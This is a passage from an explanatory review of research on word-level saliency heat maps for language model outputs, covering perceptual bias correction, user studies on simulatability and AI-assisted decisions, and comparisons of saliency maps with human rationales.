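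$$p = u(s_{\text{corr}},\, x), \qquad p_{\text{ref}} = u(s_{\text{orig}},\, x_{\text{ref}}), \qquad b = p - p_{\text{ref}}$$

$p$ is how important the word will seem in its actual context with its current, corrected colour. The target, $p_{\text{ref}}$, is how important a word with the original score would seem in the reference context. The difference $b$ is the predicted bias, which is positive when readers will overrate the word compared with the reference and negative when they will underrate it.

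The procedure starts from the original scores and goes through the sentence word by word, $K$ times in all. On pass $k$, it changes each score by a small amount against the sign of $b$:

$$s_{\text{corr}} \leftarrow s_{\text{corr}} - \alpha\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{K}\right)^2 \operatorname{sgn}(b)$$

The procedure uses only the sign of $b$. The first step has size $\alpha$ and later ones shrink towards zero, so the score settles instead of jumping back and forth around the target. If a step would take the score below 0 or above 1, the procedure sets the score to 0 or 1. Schuff and colleagues could not solve for each word separately because changing one word's colour can change the rank of all the others, and rank affects perception.

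The next two steps, for the full stop in Don's review, use invented numbers. The full stop's original score is 0.85, $\alpha$ is 0.05, $K$ is 10, and the reference prediction $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 8.0.

1. A full stop is short and unemotive, so the regression predicts that it will seem less important than the reference, with $p = 7.6$. The bias is $7.6 - 8.0 = -0.4$. Since it is negative, the score goes up by the full step of 0.05, to 0.90.
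2. At 0.90, the prediction rises to $p = 8.1$. The bias is now $+0.1$, so the score goes down. The step is $0.05 \times 0.9^2 = 0.0405$, and the score becomes 0.8595.

The second step overshoots, but the next ones are smaller. If the prediction keeps rising by 0.1 for every 0.01 of score, the full stop ends up at about 0.89 after ten passes. Readers would see a slightly deeper red than the explanation method's original score would produce.

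Two further choices affect the result. People differ in how high they rate words, so Schuff and colleagues averaged every prediction over all 7,500 combinations of the 50 participants and 150 sentences. To find a neutral reference context, they generated 10,001 random contexts, predicted the perceived importance of a score of 0.5 in each, and took the one with the median prediction. The selected context has a capitalised word of 24.6 letters with strongly negative sentiment, in a sentence of 4.1 words shown roughly 130th in the session.

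They point out that such an odd word does no harm because it only provides a level for comparison. But they dropped all words of 20 or more letters before fitting the regression, so the prediction for this word goes beyond the data. The median of random contexts also may not be typical of the words people read. If it lies above the usual level, the procedure will make most words darker.

Schuff and colleagues report that the correction removed 94.9% of the bias for "Great people!", 100% for "Horrible service." and 84.3% for "I remain unhappy." These percentages were calculated with the same regression that guided the correction, not from readers' responses, so they measure how close the procedure came to its own target. They can fall short of 100%, for example when a score reaches 0 or 1 and cannot move any further. The third experiment tested whether people read the corrected maps more evenly.

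### Three displays compared

The three displays in that experiment were ordinary heat maps, corrected heat maps and bars, all based on Integrated Gradients scores. The bars are separate from the text and have the same width for every word. Each bar has a visible top and bottom, so a reader can judge its height against 0 and 1 without looking for the darkest word in the sentence.

The table shows which irrelevant factors affected the ratings in each display, after taking the score into account.

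| Factor | Ordinary heat map | Corrected heat map | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes (p < 0.0001) | Yes (p = 0.02) | No (p = 0.38) |
| Place in the session | No (p = 0.26) | No (p = 0.64) | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Rank of the score | Yes (p = 0.0002) | Yes (p < 0.0001) | Yes (p < 0.0001) |
| Sentence length | No (p = 0.23) | Yes (p < 0.0001) | No (p = 0.90) |
| Sentiment of the word | No (p = 0.06) | Yes (p = 0.002) | No (p = 0.051) |
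| Word frequency | Yes (p < 0.0001) | Yes (p < 0.0001) | Yes (p < 0.0001) |
| Capitalisation | No (p = 0.43) | Yes (p = 0.02) | No (p = 0.45) |
| Place in the sentence | No (p = 0.98) | No (p = 0.96) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Grammatical role | No (p = 0.34) | No (p = 0.20) | No (p = 0.58) |

Schuff and colleagues hoped that bars would remove the effect of word length, and they did. The estimated curve is practically flat, so long and short words with equal bars got the same ratings. The researchers had also expected bars to remove the effect of rank, but it remained. Even with a fixed top and bottom in view, people rated a word partly by how it compared with the rest of the sentence.

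The bars also lowered ratings overall, by 0.6 units on the latent scale, or a little under half a point in the middle of the rating scale. That is neither good nor bad in itself. More encouragingly, ratings of the bars did not depend on the order in which participants saw the three displays (p = 0.56), whereas ratings of both coloured displays did. People seem to interpret a bar in much the same way whatever they have seen before it.

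The correction did much worse. The ordinary maps showed no significant effect of place in the session (p = 0.26), so there may have been nothing to remove, although Schuff and colleagues call the correction successful here because the curve is flat for the corrected maps but not for the ordinary ones. The correction also replaced one word-length distortion with another that the researchers describe as equally distorting, and it raised ratings by 1.1 units, roughly 0.8 of a point, mainly for words with low scores. Six of the nine irrelevant factors significantly affected ratings of the corrected maps, compared with three for the ordinary ones.

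One likely reason is that the procedure learned its corrections from random scores and review sentences rated by other people. It makes words in long sentences redder because the earlier participants had underrated them. If the new participants did not underrate them, the correction creates the opposite bias. This would explain why sentence length had a strong effect with corrected colours but none with the other two displays. A correction fitted to the same scores and the same readers might work better, though Schuff and colleagues did not test one. They suspect that belief biases, in particular, differ so much between people that a correction would have to adapt to each reader.

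### Whether to show a score other than the computed one

Even a perfect correction would improve comprehension only by making the display inaccurate. Don's full stop has a score of 0.85, but in the invented example the display shows 0.89 so that readers perceive 0.85.

One defence of changing the colours is that the original scale was only a design choice. Schuff and colleagues showed a score of 0.5 as half-saturated red, but another designer could have chosen a steeper scale. A heat map is meant to give people the right idea of the scores, so if a different red does this better, insisting on the original seems pedantic.

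But an ordinary colour scale, however steep, gives words with the same score the same shade and words with higher scores darker shades, so a legend can explain it. The correction has none of these properties. It depends on the position in the session, so the same word in the same sentence can have one shade early on and another later. A word can even be darker than one with a slightly higher score. This will mislead developers who compare shades carefully, as they should, more than casual readers.

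People can also underrate a word because they doubt the explanation. The participant who gave a red full stop a 3 saw the colour and doubted it. Making the full stop redder would counter that doubt, but this brings the reader closer to the truth about the model only if the map is faithful. Otherwise, the correction makes a false map more convincing, and the procedure does not include a check for whether the map is faithful.

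Bars avoid the conflict because their height shows the score, but people may not like them. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, five medical experts each sorted 200 abstracts by type of study, with attention weights displayed as background colour, as the darkness of the letters or as a horizontal bar under each word. They rated the bars least helpful for every type of article. For systematic reviews, bars averaged 1.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for background colour. The experts also reported more frustration with bars (49 out of 100) than with background colour (30) or plain text (28).

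The workload figures are only a rough indication because they come from five people whose answers varied greatly. Those bars also sat among the lines of a long abstract, whereas Schuff and colleagues put theirs next to a single short sentence. Neither of the experts' judgements was about accuracy, and people can prefer a display that they read less evenly. Still, if a designer uses bars in a long text to remove the effect of word length, readers may stop looking at them.

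### Colours over text that a model has written

A sentiment classifier outputs one label, which one heat map can explain. A chatbot's answer has hundreds of words, and each could have its own heat map over the question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that researchers have adapted saliency methods to such outputs. But no reader will look through hundreds of maps, and recent experiments with people have mostly coloured the answer itself, using something other than saliency.

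*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested a display that looks just like a saliency heat map but has a different meaning. Deeper red behind a word meant that the language model had given that word a lower probability when writing it. The study recruited 275 people and analysed responses from the 192 who passed the screening and attention checks, none of whom had a medical job. Each person got eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could check links or search the web before deciding. One group of 48 saw the word-level colours, could point at a word to see its exact value, and could hide colours below a threshold they chose. Another group saw no uncertainty information.

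The group that saw words coloured to signal doubt agreed with the model more often than the group without colours (73.0% of cases against 67.4%), although such colours ought to make people more careful. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the model was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%), so accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 64.8% and 65.7%. Villavicencio and colleagues think that word-level cues provide local reassurance. That would make sense if people assumed that the uncoloured words had been checked and approved. A low probability, however, may only mean that the model could have phrased something differently. Some participants used the colours as a guide to what needed checking, and others called them "visual noise".

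The result is barely significant, and the study made many comparisons. A diagram of the answer's reasoning steps, each with its own uncertainty, did not raise agreement. But people who saw it clicked on links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty. It is unclear how much of this is due to the display, because the model was asked to state the diagram's uncertainty values, rather than having them calculated from word probabilities.

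Highlights can save time. In *HoT*, short for "highlighted chain of thought", the language model marks the facts in its answer that it takes from the question. *HoT* (2025) reports that, over 240 cases, people needed nearly 25% less time to decide whether an answer was correct with the highlights than without them. But the paper also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate. These highlights are generated by the model to show what it used and, unlike saliency scores, don't attempt to measure what influenced the answer.

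Mei, Liu and Zhuang (2026) argue that showing people uncertainty is not the same as helping them manage it. Their system, *U-Lens*, lists the uncertain parts of a long answer in order of priority instead of colouring the text, and gives context and suggested actions for each part. Eighteen people used both U-Lens and a display with simple confidence cues. With U-Lens, they checked answers more efficiently and found the work less demanding. Because U-Lens changes the unit displayed, the order and the advice all at once, we can't tell from the experiment which of these helped.

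## Whether saliency helps people predict, check or change a model

A reader who underrates the red full stop in Don's review can still guess that the model calls the review positive. The mistake matters when their task depends on the full stop. Researchers have therefore given people tasks that, unlike the importance ratings, have right answers. People had to predict a model's output, make a decision with the model's help, or edit a text until the output changed. On most of these tasks, people with saliency explanations did about as well as people without them.

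### Predicting the output

In forward simulation, a person guesses the model's output for a new text. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a text and the model's output, then guesses the output for an altered version of the text. A control group sees the same texts and outputs but no explanations.

People can guess a model's output correctly without having learned anything about the model. If they see the explanation while guessing, they may be able to read the output off it. LIME's display can include the predicted probability, and in a map with red for positive words and blue for negative ones, the more common colour probably indicates the output. If the model is usually right, people can guess its output by answering the question themselves. If they are allowed to skip items, a method that explains only easy cases will look better than it is.

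Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, blocked all of these. In their forward test, participants studied explanations for one set of texts and predicted the model's outputs for another. In the counterfactual test, participants saw explanations for the original texts but not for the altered ones. Hase and Bansal chose the texts so that the model was wrong on half, and the alterations so that half changed the output. Participants had to answer every item.

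The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In total, they took 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses, about half on a model that classifies film-review excerpts and the rest on one that predicts people's income from personal records. In the forward test, each participant studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions, so each participant served as their own control.

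Without explanations, participants correctly predicted the film-review model's output 62.7% of the time. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a margin of error of ±9.6 points. Four other kinds of explanation, one of which combined all the rest, changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +3.8 points, none of them significantly. On the income records, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points (p = 0.014), but this was the best result among ten combinations of method and data, and it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

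Hase and Bansal attribute any gain in the second round to the explanations, but they had no control group that did the second round without explanations. Seeing the same examples again may help on its own. Such practice would inflate the gains, so it could account for part of the 11.3 points but can't explain why LIME added so little on text.

One item shows why the task was hard. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the garbled version "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events" as negative. LIME listed five words for the original sentence, including the three that changed, but gave each a weight below 0.04. Participants could not have told from these weights that changing the three words would flip the output. Across all explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right.

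Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. LIME got the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.8, although it had barely helped participants. On text, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in participants' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings and accuracy could still be weakly linked, but ratings are a poor substitute for testing people.

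### Belief bias in comparisons of methods

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that an experiment with a good model can mislead researchers about which explanation method is best. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. For example, people more often reject the valid argument "no animals can fly, all birds are animals, so no birds can fly" than the same argument about cats. In a simulation test, people can likewise give the answer they believe, and because a good model mostly gives the outputs people expect, they can score well without using the explanation.

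To control for this, González and colleagues added a model that would not behave as anyone expected. Both of their main models answered questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. The researchers trained the good one to answer correctly, which it did for about 75% of the questions, and the other to always choose the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage. They tested each model on ordinary passages and on passages with an added distractor sentence of a kind that fools models but not people.

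The 123 crowdworkers each saw 35 questions, selected the words they thought the model would choose, and then saw its actual choice. A control group saw no highlights. The other groups saw highlights on the ten highest-scoring tokens for the start and for the end of the model's answer, scored by either Integrated Gradients or plain gradients. Plain gradients measure the output's sensitivity only at the input, not along a path from a baseline. The table gives the share of crowdworkers' answers that matched the model's.

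| Model and passages | No highlights | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Good model, distractors | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Last-word model, ordinary passages | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Last-word model, distractors | 12% | 63% | 72% |

Integrated Gradients did better than plain gradients on the good model with ordinary passages, which is the usual test. On the last-word model, plain gradients did better by up to 11 points, a significant difference. Which method ranked higher therefore depended on whether people's own beliefs could help them.

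The reversal depends on leaving out each participant's first 15 answers, which the researchers treated as a learning period because accuracy with highlights rose at around that point. In the complete data, plain gradients do better in all four rows, by 11 points with the good model and about 30 with the last-word model (64% against 34% on ordinary passages). A test with only the good model would still have missed most of the difference between the methods. Integrated Gradients seems to have taken people longer to learn. Each of the twelve conditions also had only about ten people, so a few quick or careless participants could have shifted a result.

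The control group, which saw no highlights, clearly showed belief bias. With the last-word model and ordinary passages, these people gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time and the model's answer 16% of the time, although they saw the model's actual choice after every question. People shown highlights from plain gradients gave the correct answer 6% of the time and the model's answer 69% of the time.

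Some of that improvement probably comes from reading the answer off the highlights, which stayed on the screen while people guessed. Hase and Bansal hid them, but González and colleagues object that people cannot learn how a model behaves from a handful of examples and will fall back on their own beliefs. They consider a limit of ten highlighted tokens a sufficient safeguard, but answers to factual questions are often shorter than that. With the good model, people who saw Integrated Gradients found the *correct* answer 88% of the time, compared with 46% without highlights, which suggests that the highlights often marked it.

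A separate experiment avoided this problem by showing 48 people the highlights for two models side by side and asking which model would perform better. When choosing between the good model and the last-word model, people were right 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% with plain gradients, which was not a significant difference. The researchers then replaced the last-word model with a smaller version of BERT that scored about 20 points lower than the good model on a standard measure of answer quality. Accuracy was 85% with plain gradients but fell to 52% with Integrated Gradients, no better than guessing. Here the control did change the conclusion, and the researchers didn't drop any data.

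In that harder comparison, about half of the comments on Integrated Gradients complained of irrelevant words, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. The method may be at fault, or the good model may have relied on words that people find irrelevant. González and colleagues leave open whether Integrated Gradients was the more faithful method. If it was, an engineer might have made better use of it than a crowdworker.

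### Deciding with the model's help

Someone who moderates posts or checks reviews has to decide each case correctly, whatever the model predicts. An experiment on such decisions needs one control group that works alone and another that sees the model's prediction without an explanation. Without the second group, the benefit of the prediction will look like a benefit of the explanation.

People's accuracy may improve only because they agree with the model more often. If the model is much more accurate than the person, anything that increases their agreement with it will improve their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the model is wrong.

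Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by crowdworkers. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. Without help from the model, people were right 51.1% of the time, about chance, while a linear model reached 87%. One display highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in blue, with darker shades for larger weights. Lai and Tan used the same colour for words that pointed to "fake" and words that pointed to "genuine", so that the highlighting would not reveal the prediction.

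Heat maps alone improved people's accuracy only slightly. Showing the model's prediction alone raised it to 61.9%, and showing both raised it to 72.5%. Telling people that the model was about 87% accurate worked just as well as adding the heat map, raising their accuracy to 74.6%.

The heat map therefore seems to have added more than 10 points, but mostly through agreement. With the prediction and the heat map, people followed the model in 78.7% of cases. Let $a$ be the share of correct predictions that they followed and $b$ the share of incorrect ones. Then

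$$0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787, \qquad 0.87a + 0.13(1 - b) = 0.725$$

because following a wrong prediction is an error and rejecting it is not. The solution is $a \approx 0.79$ and $b \approx 0.74$. People followed the model almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right, and Lai and Tan found no significant difference between the two for this group. Even heat maps with randomly chosen words significantly increased agreement, to 73.4%. Real ones increased it further, so people did get something from the words, but it did little to help them spot the model's errors. Anyone who had simply accepted every prediction would have scored 87%.

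Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, removed this shortcut by choosing comments of which their model classified only 37.5% correctly. They asked 54 people to judge whether each Wikipedia comment was toxic. Another 480 people, in six groups of 80, guessed what share of those judges had called each comment toxic: under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or above 75%. They read in the instructions that the model was "not entirely reliable". Red highlights marked the text that the model identified as toxic.

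People working alone were right 54.4% of the time. Accuracy was 52.5% when people saw the model's prediction and 52.4% when they also saw highlights. Two other ways of choosing the highlights did no better. The highlights also had no effect on how often people agreed with the model (53.5% without them, 53.3% with them).

Highlights did change the errors people made. People who saw highlights but no prediction guessed too low in 35.3% of cases, compared with 27.6% for people working alone, and too high in 13.3%, compared with 17.9%. They probably concentrated on the red words and overlooked toxic passages that weren't coloured. People who saw the prediction took 11.9 seconds per comment without highlights and 10.0 seconds with them. Highlights might therefore help content moderators rule on appeals faster, but at the risk of missing whatever the model missed.

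Carton and colleagues propose a strict standard for better decisions, under which a person with an explained model should outperform both the person alone and the model alone. No group in either experiment met it. They suggest that the highlights failed because they mark offensive words, which anyone can spot, but don't show how other people will react to those words, which is the hard part to predict.

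Word highlights did better in a quiz game. *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) paired people with a computer teammate in Quizbowl. Each question appears word by word, from hard clues to easy ones, and players can interrupt to answer. They gain ten points for a correct answer and lose five for a wrong one. Players could see the computer's guesses, highlights on important words in the question, and passages from the computer's training data. The researchers switched each of these on or off at random for every question, so every player also played without help. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices, adjusting for each player's skill and each question's difficulty.

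Highlights helped experts more than any other single aid, while novices gained most from the passages. The passages may have helped novices partly because the heading above them named the computer's top guess, which gave them a shortcut. Both groups answered earlier with highlights. However, novices with help interrupted questions about as early as experts did, despite being less accurate. The researchers attributed this to too much trust in the computer.

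Experts may have benefited because they could check a highlighted clue against what they knew. The computer could also recall almost any quotation, while the players were better at wordplay and at linking several clues. In the hotel-review task, people had no knowledge they could use to correct the model. Feng and Boyd-Graber report the effects as regression coefficients, not percentages, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

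### Editing a text to change the output

A person who can't predict a model's output may still know which words affect it. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, using the same kind of fake and genuine hotel reviews. Participants guessed the model's output, saw it, and then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence. They saw the model's new output after each edit. The control group did the same task without highlights, so both groups could learn by trial and error.

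Participants could have taken a shortcut by writing a different review, so the rules required them to keep the described experience the same. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but not invent a complaint about rude staff. The researchers discarded heavily rewritten reviews and checked the others by hand. Participants could also have edited whatever was highlighted without learning anything, so a test review without highlights followed every two training reviews.

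The study had 173 participants, about 25 in each group. Each person got 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, and worked with either a linear model, which adds up one fixed weight per word, or BERT, a neural network that uses context. The two models were about equally accurate, at 87.8% and 89.8%. The table shows how far people lowered the model's confidence, in percentage points, and how often they changed its prediction in the test.

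| Model | Highlights in training | Confidence lowered, training | Confidence lowered, test | Verdict changed, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | The model's own word weights | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Word weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
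| BERT | The same weights, plus a list of cue words | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

With the linear model, highlights helped a lot while people could see them, but most of the advantage disappeared in the test. The remaining 3-point advantage has borderline statistical significance. Arora and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 in their text but only below 0.1 in their results table, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0.

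For BERT, Integrated Gradients helped only while the highlights were visible, and LIME did not help at all. Information about a different model did help. The researchers had trained a linear model to imitate BERT's verdicts on 13,700 other hotel reviews, which it did with 88.2% accuracy. They used its weights to highlight words and listed the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict. People who had seen both the highlights and the list during training lowered BERT's confidence in the test by 14.3 points more than the control group, after adjustment for which reviews they saw. The highlights without the list gave a borderline advantage of 5.0 points.

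A likely reason is that a linear model's weights are the same in every review. If "my" counts towards "fake" in one review, it does so in the next, and people can remember that. LIME and Integrated Gradients explain what BERT did with one review, and the same word may matter less in another. The list gave more guidance by showing people what to look for in any review and which words to add. It scores words for the whole model instead of for one text, so it is not a saliency explanation.

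None of the highlights made people significantly better than their control group at guessing the verdicts. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 61% across the groups. Arora and colleagues would have missed the large benefit of the cue words if they had measured only simulatability, as most earlier experiments did.

### What a null result can mean

A heat map can fail to help people even when its scores are faithful. The linear model's weights are exact, but they did not help people guess its verdicts (54.5% with them, 53.1% without). In other cases the explanation method may be the problem, because unfaithful scores can lead people to focus on the wrong words. LIME's scores for BERT could be an example.

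People may also have misread the saliency map. The distortions from word length and similar factors seem too small to hide a large benefit, and people clearly noticed the highlights. With LIME, 67% of the first words that participants replaced were among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review. But participants may have noticed a word without understanding its score. None of these experiments measured comprehension, so none can rule out misreading. Testing for it would require the same people to rate the importance shown and do the task.

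A faithful saliency map that people read correctly can still lack the information they need. The LIME weights for "bittersweet" did not show that three changes together would flip the model's prediction, and the words highlighted in red in a toxic comment did not show how many readers would object to it.

The task can also be at fault. It may be too easy, like guessing the verdict on Don's review, or too hard, as with fake reviews. If people guess hardly better than chance even after 20 rounds of practice, highlights of any kind may be unable to make a visible difference.

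Finally, the experiment may have been too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. For LIME on film reviews, the margin of 9.6 points implies a standard error of about 4.9, so

$$\text{smallest effect likely to be detected} \approx 2.8 \times 4.9 \approx 14 \text{ points}$$

Hase and Bansal would probably have missed a gain of 8 points, which would be well worth having. They urge caution about their results because the margins of error are wide.

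The toxicity experiment is much harder to dismiss in this way. Carton and colleagues recruited enough participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points, a number they chose in advance, and the observed difference was 0.1 points. People also had plenty of room to improve on 52.5%. Carton and colleagues' explanation, that the highlights lacked the information people needed, is the most plausible. But it applies only to highlights without shades, and about half of the comments had little or no highlighting.

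### Recent studies and large language models

Recent experiments that measure people's performance have mostly tested other kinds of explanation, while studies of word-level scores for large language models have tended to collect opinions. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets people choose whether an explanation scores words, sentences or passages they define themselves. Ten people used it to create explanations, and in 64% of later comparisons, participants rated these human-made versions the most helpful. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports that practitioners found SHAP-based scores for a code-writing model faithful and useful. Such opinions are no evidence of faithfulness, and they don't show that people work better with the explanations.

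People may prefer other kinds of explanation to highlights. In the fake-review study *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, participants preferred explanations written by a language model to highlighted words on all six aspects they rated. The preference was strongest for satisfaction and understandability and weakest for mental effort.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) measured how well 95 participants judged whether tutors had praised students correctly. They had advice from GPT-4 models, explained either in text or with highlights in the tutor's response. Neither format significantly affected performance, and both made participants slower. The written explanations, but not the highlights, made people rely too much on the model's wrong advice. People with the model did better than people alone but worse than the model alone, as in the 2018 hotel-review study. However, the highlights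 were generated by the models as part of their advice, not computed by an explanation method.

Written explanations don't reliably help people more than saliency does. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that they made people rely more on the model but didn't raise average accuracy, because people followed both right and wrong predictions more often. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio and colleagues likewise found that colouring words by the model's uncertainty raised agreement but not accuracy.

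Two studies had better results with text explanations. In *BiasX* (2023), which had over 450 participants, free-text explanations helped people detect subtly toxic posts, the kind of task on which red highlights had failed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People answered 72.5% correctly when they saw the model's prediction and an explanation written by a language model, compared with 48.5% when they saw the prediction alone. With the explanation, they also beat the model, which scored 60% by itself. People can check a written argument step by step, which they can't do with a heat map, and this may be why text helps on logic questions.

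Another alternative to saliency is to show people similar examples. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues that compared the two on one text task and one tabular-data task. Only the examples improved people's overall performance.

Such experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to replace the participants with language models. When *Beyond Proxy Metrics* tried this on the text task from Chen's experiment, the models were already so accurate without explanations that there was little room for improvement. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can also predict the output without using the explanation. People do the same when they answer from their own beliefs, but a capable model needs the explanation even less than they do.

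## Comparison with the words people would mark themselves

Researchers can ask people once which words justify a label and then compare any number of heat maps with the answers, which avoids the cost of a new experiment for each map. The words a person marks are called a human rationale, and a map that matches them well is called plausible. Researchers disagree about whether saliency explanations should match human rationales at all.

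### Asking people for their reasons

The words people mark in a text can depend on the instructions they are given. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked people to judge the sentiment of a sentence and mark all the words that showed evidence for their choice. For common-sense questions, they asked people to mark each word whose removal would make them less confident in their answer. In "Great service, thanks Don.", for example, the word "thanks" is evidence of a positive review, but removing it would make few people less confident as long as "Great" is still there.

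Most projects tell annotators the correct label and ask for reasons. Jakobsen and colleagues let people choose the label themselves, because people often go wrong when they explain someone else's decision. People can also be wrong about the reasons for their own decisions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. A human rationale therefore shows what someone considers a good reason, which may not be what led them to the label.

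Annotators also have to know how much to mark. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined seven datasets with human rationales into one benchmark, with texts ranging from single sentences to full reports of medical trials. Some of the original annotators had marked only enough evidence to justify the label. A heat map that highlights good evidence they left unmarked will score too low when compared with their rationales. DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark *all* the evidence in some of the texts. In 50 film reviews marked this way, the rationales covered 19.1% of the text, compared with 7.5% in 150 reviews with only the original marks.

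### Scoring a heat map on six words

Don's review has six items to mark, counting the comma and the full stop. Suppose an annotator marks "Great" and "thanks". The table compares this rationale with two maps of the same model, the faithful one from the earlier example and an unfaithful one. The faithful map now includes small scores for the words that were nearly white. All the numbers are invented.

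| Word | Annotator's mark | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | Yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| service | No | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| , | No | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| thanks | Yes | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Don | No | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| . | No | 0.85 | 0.05 |

A map has scores where the annotator has only yes or no, so the usual first step is to keep the $k$ highest-scoring words, with $k$ set to the typical length of a human rationale. With $k = 2$, the faithful map selects the full stop and "Great". Precision is the share of the selected words that the annotator also marked, here 1/2. Recall is the share of the annotator's words that the map selected, also 1/2. The F1 score combines them:

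$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.5$$

With $k = 3$, the map also selects "thanks". Precision rises to 2/3, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.8, although the map is the same.

Average precision does not need a cut-off. It goes down the map's ranking, notes the precision at each word that the annotator marked, and takes the mean. In the faithful map, "Great" comes second, when one of two words is a match, and "thanks" comes third, when two of three are:

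$$\text{average precision} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.58$$

That is hardly better than chance. A random ranking of the six words would score 0.53 on average over the 15 possible pairs of positions for the two marked words.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two annotators, corrects for chance. With $k = 2$, the map and the annotator treat four of the six words alike: both select "Great", and both leave out "service", "Don" and the comma. The observed agreement $p_o$ is therefore 0.67. If each of them picked two words at random, the expected agreement $p_e$ would be 0.56, so

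$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.67 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 0.25$$

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The unfaithful map scores a perfect 1 on all of these measures. It ranks "Great" and "thanks" first, although the model's prediction depends on the full stop. The measures are calculated without using the model, so a map's score doesn't fall when the map is wrong about the model.

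### Why a rationale is not a ranking

A heat map ranks all six words. The annotator's marks only rank "Great" and "thanks" above the other four, without ordering the words within either group. Six words have 720 possible orders, and $2! \times 4! = 48$ of them are consistent with the marks. The marks determine the order of 8 of the 15 pairs of words. In a long text where people mark a share $p$ of the words, the marks determine the order of about $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs, which is 31% for the exhaustively marked film reviews.

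To correlate the map's full ranking with a human one, researchers have to make up the rest of the human order, and the result will depend on how they do it. With a partial rationale, even the 8 settled pairs are doubtful, because the annotator may have skipped a word that mattered. Neely and colleagues left an existing human benchmark out of their comparison of explanation methods because people had not annotated every token, so there was no ranking to compare with. F1 and average precision avoid ties by comparing only marked words with unmarked ones, but they still treat every unmarked word as irrelevant.

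Asking people to rank every word may not work. Neely and colleagues argue that a few strongly positive or negative words stand out in a review, but annotators may be unsure how to order the rest. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, it's unclear which is more important. With many annotators, one could rank the words by how many people marked them, but "Great" and "thanks" would tie if everybody marked both, even if they all considered "Great" a much stronger reason.

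### Film reviews in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues measured how well two annotators agreed on 96 film reviews and reported a kappa of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.80. These figures overstate the agreement because they compare each annotator with the majority vote, not with the other annotator. With only two annotators, a majority presumably means both, so each will have marked nearly every majority word, which would explain the recall of 0.99. The precision of 0.69 is more informative because it implies that roughly three in ten words that one annotator marked were missing from the other's rationale.

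The benchmark compares saliency scores with human rationales by the area under the precision-recall curve. For one BERT-based classifier of film reviews, attention weights scored 0.417, plain gradients 0.385, LIME 0.280 and random scores 0.259. The classifier was almost always right, with an F1 of 0.97. When DeYoung and colleagues instead tested the methods by deleting the highest-scoring words, LIME came first, gradients second and attention last. They take this as a sign that attention may give plausible but unfaithful explanations.

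Attention matched human rationales best on five of the seven datasets, and LIME matched them best on the other two. On common-sense questions, gradients and LIME both did worse than random scores.

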